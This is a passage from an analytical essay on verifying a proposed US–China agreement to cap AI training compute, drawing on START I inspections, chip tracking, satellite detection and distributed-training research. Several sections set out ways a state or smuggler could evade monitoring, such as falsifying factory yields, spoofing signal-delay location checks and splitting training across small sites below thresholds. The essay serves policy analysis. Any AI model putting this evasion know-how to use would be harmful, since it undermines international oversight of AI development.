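An emergency clause for compute could therefore let owners move software freely between declared sites but keep the rules on seals and chip-days for hardware. Owners could skip the 14 days' notice but would have to report the move within an hour of departure and give inspectors access within a day. If no declared site had room, the chips would go into unpowered storage.

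A government that relied on its data centres for defence might leave the agreement in a war rather than accept these terms. START I required six months' notice of withdrawal, and MIRI proposes twelve. The notice period would be of little use unless monitors stayed until it ended, because a state with 2 million H100-equivalents could perform 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in under four days. The MIRI draft obliges a departing state to cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence, but a government at war seems unlikely to cooperate.

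### Who would bear the cost

The United States would give up more than China, because American companies own most of the largest AI sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. American companies built their enormous data centres partly to train models, but under the agreement they could use them mainly to run existing ones.

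The rule on shipments would also burden the United States more. A state with 20 million H100-equivalents would need more than 1,000 shipments a year to replace its chips, ten times as many as a state with 2 million. A percentage limit like START I's would have given the larger state a proportionally larger allowance, but also let it do ten times as much secret training.

The main disadvantage for China would be the restrictions on chipmaking. The MIRI draft would require both governments to agree to any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, so the United States could keep blocking machines that Chinese factories want. The draft also restricts research into better chips and chipmaking methods, which could preserve foreign chipmakers' lead. If the agreement also banned compute abroad, Chinese companies would lose access to rented chips that they cannot import.

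The agreement would also hurt other countries. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore could lose customers, and states that did not join would find it hard to buy any AI chips. The United States and China would fund the technical body.

Neither government has seemed very willing to accept such burdens. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. The two sides did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new American rule on chips abroad took effect the same day. The two sides also agreed that humans should always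 take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

MIRI suggests starting with less demanding steps. Each country would first track the AI hardware on its own territory, and later the two would notify each other before major training runs. Neither step would require the United States to give up its lead, and the tracking would start producing the records needed for a reliable first count.

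## Checking where the compute is

Once two governments have exchanged lists of their chips, each has to check that the other's list is complete. START I's inspectors had an opening declaration, a count at the factory exit, satellites and visits to bases, and each of these has a counterpart for AI chips. A running chip can also answer a signal, and the delay in its reply shows the farthest away it could be, a check that missiles did not allow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups ten methods by the access they require. Satellites need little or no access, inspections need the suspected state's consent, and some checks need rules about the hardware.

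### The starting inventory

Inspectors would build the first inventory by comparing what owners declare with what sellers have sold. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and from server builders such as Dell and Lenovo. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records. Governments could also buy chips from small owners, including broken chips that someone might otherwise repair and use in secret.

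An appendix to their draft sets a deadline for registering clusters of each size. Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

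A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach the limit in under three hours, so inspectors would need to know the locations of the largest sites before the agreement took effect.

Sales records already account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained remainder to around a million.

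The records get worse as chips move away from the factory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Sellers can forge documents, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests using customs data to spot countries that smugglers use as intermediaries.

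Smuggling leaves the largest gap in checking where the compute is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026.

START I began with a much smaller uncertainty, limited to a few years' production of a missile that numbered in the hundreds. By contrast, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total has grown a great deal since.

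### Counting new chips at the factory

New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins these chips to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

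Koopmanschap and Barten would track every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site. They expect this to be technically sufficient today, partly because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. These judgements about the supply chain do not come from a trial, and they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

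Gate checks like those at Votkinsk would not be enough for something as small as a chip. Monitors would have to go inside the plant and account for the materials. The easiest figure to falsify would be the plant's yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a plant starts 600,000 chips in a year and 70% of them work, which gives 420,000. If it reports a yield of 65%, it can declare 390,000 working chips, record the other 30,000 as scrap, and divert them.

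Monitors could catch this by testing the rejected chips and watching the plant destroy them. They could also count memory stacks. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 30,000 hidden chips would need 150,000 stacks, which should appear in the memory makers' records. But monitors who see yields and memory orders learn commercial secrets, whereas START I's monitors never entered the missile plant.

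Location is a further problem. Votkinsk was in a country that had signed the treaty, while the most important chip plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. The United States and China could not admit monitors to TSMC's plants there without the agreement of Taiwan's government, which might have to accept Chinese monitors as well. China would have to accept an arrangement that treated Taiwan's government as able to give that agreement. Huawei's chips would need a separate count in China.

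Once a chip leaves the factory, it is easier to identify than a missile. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to prove its identity while running. The key is much harder to copy than a serial number on a label.

### Finding sites from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Analysts can estimate the site's power from the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

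The method can also go badly wrong. When Epoch's analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

Epoch AI's survey began in 2025 with 13 large American sites. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. That is a large share for a small organisation using mostly public sources. But most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce projects and local governments publish permits, so the survey is weak evidence about sites that someone wants to hide.

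MIRI's estimates of what inspectors could find depend on size. They appear in the notes to a draft treaty published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The table lists them alongside the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. Its power figures range from their rough estimate of 1 kW per H100 to the 1.4 kW assumed earlier, which includes more of the supporting equipment.

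| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | MIRI's estimate | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | Hard to hide | Large building, substation, heat |
| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | Can probably be found | Cooling equipment unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | Uncertain | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| Below 100 | Below 0.14 MW | Difficult | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

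Independent evidence supports the break at around 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Cooling equipment may explain the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hotel.

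Clymer's is only one study, and its detection rate does not show how many ordinary buildings such a classifier would flag by mistake. The limit may also rise when measured in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies that computing capacity per megawatt grows by about 43% a year. A new 10 MW site can hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026, and a new site with the same power could hold about 25,000 two years later.

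Electricity records can also help locate data centres, which use power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check individually. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses are large enough to use that much power. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the American government has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

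Utilities might not share their records with foreign inspectors, but satellite images show transmission lines. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting heavy users of power, such as aluminium smelters, to make sure nobody has converted them into data centres. A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred MW.

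Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. They use the million or so unexplained chips as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is probably too high, since a cluster that size would need about a gigawatt of power, which would be hard to hide.

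*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines how well heat, sound and images would reveal one, and says it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough for frontier training. Human sources may help more with hidden sites, because a large data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers of specialised parts, any of whom might talk or leave records.

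Large data centres are in some ways easier to find than mobile missiles were, because they give off heat whenever they are in use, while a launcher could sit under trees with its engine off and still be useful. But a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a container shorter than an SS-25's canister, and a container beside an office building attracts less attention than a missile launcher in a forest.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

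To check a chip's location remotely, a server at a known address sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. At 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t\ \text{km}$$

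If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the server. Each server's measurement places the chip inside a circle, so with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. The chip is usually closer than the maximum distance because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that internet providers could supply maps of their networks to improve the estimates.

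Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method's best precision is about 20 miles (32 km). At the speed of light in fibre, that corresponds to a third of a millisecond. This is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than Shanghai, but not always that it is in Malaysia rather than Singapore, which is across a narrow strait. The limited precision is a more serious weakness for a dispersal limit, because the method could not distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared warehouse 10 km away.

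An owner can also try to falsify the measurement. Adding delay makes a chip seem farther away than it is. Making it seem nearer is harder, but possible if the inspectors judge distance by typical network speeds. Suppose replies from 300 km away normally take 6 milliseconds. A smuggler with a fast, direct cable could place the chip 500 km away, add a little delay, and still reply in 6 milliseconds. Inspectors who used only the physical limit would avoid this mistake, but would learn just that the chip was within 600 km. More servers near likely smuggling routes would narrow the range.

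Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary could take control of the servers. A government might instead extract a chip's key and use another device to respond in its place. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined state, so the method is better suited to catching smugglers than governments. It also fails when a chip is switched off, so inspectors would lose track of chips during shipping and storage, when an owner could most easily divert them. An agreement could treat any chip that doesn't respond as missing until its owner presented it.

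Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and the network of servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same underlying study for a lower total of under $1 million over several years. Even the higher figure is small compared with the price of one data centre.

Developers have already made a basic version work on H100s. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). NVIDIA has not given a start date. The software uses server data as well as signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging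 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also plans to send inspectors to customers' sites.

The United States may soon require something similar by law. Under the Chip Security Act, exported AI chips would need a mechanism for detecting diversion. A House committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, although the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).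 On 3 December, the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose inspections or company declarations instead of signal-delay checks, and would give it up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. The bill covers only exports, so it would leave out chips in American data centres and chips that Huawei makes. In an agreement between the United States and China, China would be unlikely to accept measurements from servers that NVIDIA ran, and each side would want to use its own servers.

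Even a correct location does not show who is using a chip. The UN board points out that developers can get around location checks by renting data centres in other countries.

### Inspecting the racks

Inspectors still have to visit sites to settle the doubts that other methods raise. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the owner supplies an inventory, a floor plan and delivery records. The inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory.

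A smuggling case shows why checking serial numbers alone is not enough. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced machines that had already gone to China with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present and testing whether the equipment works. The most reliable test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its key.

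Inspections also work better when they are a surprise. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows merely "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move evidence. START I kept large containers from leaving a site before inspectors arrived, but a compute agreement would have to stop much smaller packages.

Video inspections cost less, but an owner could use AI to fake the video. Inspectors can make that harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material.

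Another option is to ask for individual chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials choose serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If an owner has secretly removed a share *f* of the chips on its list, the chance that a request for *n* chips includes at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 2% of the chips are missing, a request for 50 has a 64% chance of including a missing one, and a request for 150 has a 95% chance. The size of the total stock barely affects these odds. In a treaty between rivals, the chips would probably go to a neutral laboratory, since neither side would want to send its hardware to the other's embassy.

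Random requests, like START I's visits to declared bases, cannot find anything that was never on the list. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its inspections of declared facilities failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. The MIRI draft therefore includes challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention lets a member request a visit to any location in another member's territory, a right that START I did not give. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests inspecting data centres during construction, so that owners cannot build hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

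### If 2 percent of the chips are missing

Suppose a state has 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for all but 2%, or 40,000. If these are H100s, they need about 56 MW. If they are among the newest chips, they need about 33 MW. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, the missing chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{40{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 25{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 7\ \text{hours}$$

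The AI chips hidden by a 2% error could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The same error mattered much less with missiles, since it would have hidden only seven warheads in a stock of 350 SS-25s.

The gap might also have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 2 million chips would discard about 9,000 a year, so four and a half years of poor disposal records could explain the whole gap. An inventory of China's chips accurate to 2% would be remarkable, because estimates of smuggled H100s alone differ by 900,000.

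No inventory could be accurate enough to enforce the MIRI draft's limit by itself, because about 130 chips, less than 0.01% of 2 million, could break it between declarations. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could tolerate a gap of about 13,000 chips, or 0.65%. Under the draft's limit, they would also have to look for missing chips from outside, and their chances of finding them would depend on how the state had divided the chips.

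| How the state hides 40,000 H100-equivalents | Power per site | Chance of finding a site from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One site of 40,000 | 33–56 MW | Good, unless the state conceals it well |
| Four sites of 10,000 | 8–14 MW | Fair, near the limit of satellite detection |
| Forty sites of 1,000 | 0.8–1.4 MW | Uncertain |
| 400 sites of 100 | 80–140 kW | Poor |

A single new building with 40,000 chips would be well above the size at which Clymer's classifier found every data centre. The state could hide the chips better in part of a working aluminium smelter, which already has heavy power lines and gives off a lot of heat. To find them there, inspectors would probably need a tip-off and the right to enter.

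Dividing the chips among forty ordinary buildings would make each site harder to find, but it would also require more leases, deliveries and staff. The state could carry out a large training run only if it could get the forty sites to train the same model together.

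## When one training run is spread over many sites

A mobile missile keeps one serial number wherever it goes, can be in only one place at a time, and can't be split between two bases. But the owner of forty buildings with 1,000 AI chips each can connect them to work as one machine, and can copy the finished model to any other computer. START I's drafters faced neither problem. How well a limit on compute dispersal works therefore depends partly on how much a developer loses by splitting up its chips.

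### How distant sites train one model

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In ordinary training, many groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different data. At each step, every group works out how the parameters should change, then the groups average their results and apply the same changes to all the copies. The next step cannot start until the slowest group has finished. Microsoft explains that one slow link leaves the rest of the chips idle.

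Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. If a site sends and receives 32 bits per parameter at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, one exchange takes

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32}{60 \times 10^6} \approx 716{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 8.3\ \text{days}$$

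and the whole run would take more than 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps and only then averages the accumulated changes with the other sites. Developers can also make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. The developers of *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model trained over the internet, compressed their exchanges more than 146-fold. In Epoch AI's example, these savings multiply:

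| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 32 bits per parameter | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 470 | 8.3 days | 10.7 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 470 | 25 hours | 16 months |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold | 470 | 1.4 hours | 27 days |

A site can also keep training while it sends, which hides much of the remaining delay.

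The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight harms the model about as much as dividing the computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same harm, a run across *n* sites needs

$$1.5^{\log_8 n}$$

times as much computing as a run at one site. That is about twice as much for forty sites and six times as much for 10,000. The 40,000 missing chips in the earlier example could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at one site, so they would need about two months to do equivalent work in forty buildings. This extrapolates from small experiments, but the loss would have to be many times larger to make the run impractical.

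*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used a newer version of the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across data centres in four American regions. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

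Two other results matter more for a dispersal limit. Douillard's team deliberately disabled whole groups of chips, and training continued without them until they recovered and rejoined. A rival would therefore not stop a project by sabotaging one site. The team also mixed two generations of chips in one run without harming the model, so the old chips that a company replaces at a declared site could still be used in a secret run elsewhere.

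### Companies that link their own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training run. In the first, one organisation coordinates the run across several sites. In the second, many independent contributors lend their chips over the internet. A state that hid a training run in small buildings would combine the central control of the first kind with the small sites of the second.

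Companies have linked large sites for several years. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, according to SemiAnalysis. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as further examples, but note that the distances between the sites are not public.

Microsoft's linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are probably the largest publicly known pair. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates that the Wisconsin site has 446,000 H100-equivalents, rising to about 4.5 million in 2028. With Atlanta's 769,000, the pair has about 1.2 million, less than Colossus 2 alone. Microsoft announced the link without giving the size of any run split between the two sites.

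Developers still do some of their largest runs at one site. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run up to September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026). Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta credits its Muse models to its Prometheus cluster. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI found that a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites was feasible, but expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. That may be changing. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of this size were outgrowing single data centres.

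Smaller companies can now buy the same service. In October, WhiteFibre began selling two data centres 83 km apart as a single cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, they would be two sites, but under MIRI's draft agreement they would be one cluster whenever they worked on the same job. MIRI's definition suits a treaty better, but inspectors could apply it only if they knew what the chips were doing.

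### Networks of small contributors

The networks of small contributors are far behind. The table compares three recent runs, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data.

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Contributors with at least eight B200 chips each | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
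| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100 chips in five data centres | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Of the three runs, Covenant-72B used the most compute, about half the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. *Agora* (2026), which describes the Pluralis run, reports that it took 40 days and was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the largest of the three models, but the developers stopped training it after two days to save money. That run is good evidence that such a network can train at a useful speed, about 65% of a data centre's, but weak evidence that it can produce a good model.

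In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, a leading model of that year. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew fivefold. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers would supply enough chips to sustain that growth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy roughly a gigawatt of AI chips. Epoch AI concluded that these networks might grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade.

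This forecast is reassuring about hobbyists and start-ups, but it has little bearing on a government that has kept 40,000 chips off its list, because that government doesn't need to recruit anyone. The relevant finding for such a case is Epoch AI's technical conclusion that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible.

### MIRI's study of evasion

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study published in May, Rahman (2026) asked whether a well-funded developer could evade MIRI's own draft agreement by keeping every cluster within its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman built a simulator that assumes ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second with a delay of 100 milliseconds. It gives the developer about two years, while the authorities watch power use, internet traffic and satellite images and inspect suspicious buildings.

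The two-year limit comes from a simple argument. A long run is pointless if a later one with better chips, better methods and more money can overtake it. The longest sensible run is therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the MIRI agreement would slow all three, which stretches *T* to 740 days. An agreement that successfully slowed AI would thus give a cheat more time.

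The simulator lowers its figure for the computing done by these networks to account for infrequent exchanges, compression and drift between copies. Drift usually causes the largest loss, between 10% and 85%. The last column of the table also accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a small model for too long.

| FLOP, after losses from splitting the run | Where the figure comes from | Sites | Hardware cost | FLOP in one well-designed run that would give an equally good model |
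|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI draft's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act's threshold for safety evaluations | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | California's transparency law, SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^25 FLOP, evasion takes about three times as long as training in one place. The 34 sites need two years, while the same chips in one building would need about nine months. The slowdown grows steeply for larger runs. Rahman's figures imply that the 75,000 or so chips in the last row would need less than three weeks in one building, so dividing them into clusters of 16 slows them down about fortyfold. The 16-chip threshold therefore makes a large secret run very slow but does not prevent it. A threshold of 1,000 chips would slow the run far less.

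The table supports a weaker conclusion than Rahman's, which is that such networks could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. For $3.8 billion, the developer gets the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Newer methods and data would make the result better than GPT-4, and Rahman considers the memory adjustment too harsh in milder cases. Even so, the developer would wait two years for a model with about a third of the effective compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

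The figures for the largest runs are also uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulator mainly to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. Rahman also assumed that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good data and that no site reports late. But Rahman at first assumed only 16-fold compression, and Covenant-72B later achieved 146-fold with almost no loss of quality.

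### What the memory threshold adds

MIRI's limit of 1,280 GB of high-speed memory per undeclared cluster restricts the size of the model that each site can hold. Training needs memory for each parameter and for several related numbers, about 14 bytes in all by Rahman's figures. The largest model that fits in an undeclared cluster therefore falls from about 240 billion parameters to

$$\frac{1{,}280 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes}}{14\ \text{bytes}} \approx 91\ \text{billion}$$

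A developer who wants a larger model has to divide each copy among several sites, which then exchange data constantly over slow links. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force the developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%. MIRI had said in April that the limit would nearly double the cost of frontier-scale evasion.

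The limit would burden others little, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. But it would cover newer hardware sooner. Each Covenant contributor needed eight B200s, which by Rahman's figures for that generation of chip have about 18 H100-equivalents of computing and 1,536 GB of memory, so every contributor would have had to register.

The memory limit does not prevent the cheapest violation, the two-site run in the table. That run uses H100s with exactly 1,280 GB per site, so it formally complies with both limits. At that scale, the only defence is knowing who has the chips.

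### Are location rules obsolete?

Dispersed training threatens an agreement in several ways. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report it. They also worry that nobody could shut down a network with no central operator. MIRI points out that if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

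Monitoring the connections between sites would do little to reveal a training run. Encryption hides what the sites send, and Rahman finds that the volume would not stand out from ordinary household traffic. Capping internet speeds at 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but it would also limit everyone else to about a thirtieth of the average American download speed.

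Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* makes the opposing case, drawing on researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier run, even one spread over many buildings. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers keep records of their customers' use. Linking the sites would also require large fibre projects that are easy to notice. Kryś and colleagues agree that scattered training needs at least as many chips as ordinary training, so controls on chip sales would still matter.

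The point about ownership is the strongest of these, because splitting up a run increases the number of chips it needs. The argument about fibre has become weaker, since Google's test used existing connections and Rahman's simulated networks use ordinary broadband. Cloud records would help against a private developer but not against a government that owned its data centres or controlled the companies that ran them.

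Secrecy also gets harder as the sites multiply, because more people know about them. American securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and Rahman suggests similar rewards for reporting secret training runs. Rahman expects these to work well against companies but poorly against states, whose employees have more to fear and may be out of reach. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks somewhat better, at "high" against companies and "medium" against states.

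Rahman also recommends challenge inspections and cites New START's inspections as a precedent, but those covered only declared facilities.

These defences work better against larger runs. A network of 4,706 sites needs billions of dollars, about 75,000 chips and a large staff. A network of 34 sites needs 544 chips, and two sites need only 32, which a handful of trusted technicians could look after. Location rules backed by a good chip count could therefore make secret training risky at 10^26 FLOP, but they would be much less reliable at 10^24, the limit MIRI proposes.

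### Copies of the model

Even a perfect rule about the location of chips would not control the location of models. A large open model takes up about a terabyte, which can be sent in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or in less than half an hour at 5 gigabits a second, the upper speed in Google's test. With DiLoCo, each site needs a full copy of the model just to take part in the training.

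START I's serial numbers worked because a missile that arrived at one base had left another, but an AI model can be copied to a new site and still remain at the old one. Once a copy exists elsewhere, an attack on the data centre that trained the model comes too late. A limit on dispersal meant to keep a project exposed to sabotage therefore protects the rival only until training ends. Even during training, the rival might have to destroy every site if many sites share the work.

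Copying also makes small hidden clusters more useful, because their owner can improve an existing model instead of starting from nothing. The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model, which 16 H100s would use up in about 73 days. Kryś and colleagues consider this further training especially suitable for scattered chips. One common method, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt many tasks and rewards the successful attempts. Separate machines can generate the attempts and communicate only occasionally. Epoch AI notes that one such run used more than 800 machines.

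Some developers are trying to make models that are harder to copy. In the Pluralis run, each contributor held only one part of the model, and no single party had all the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) has the same aim for both training and using a model. Such designs protect contributors who do not trust one another, but they would not stop a state that owned every site from combining the parts.

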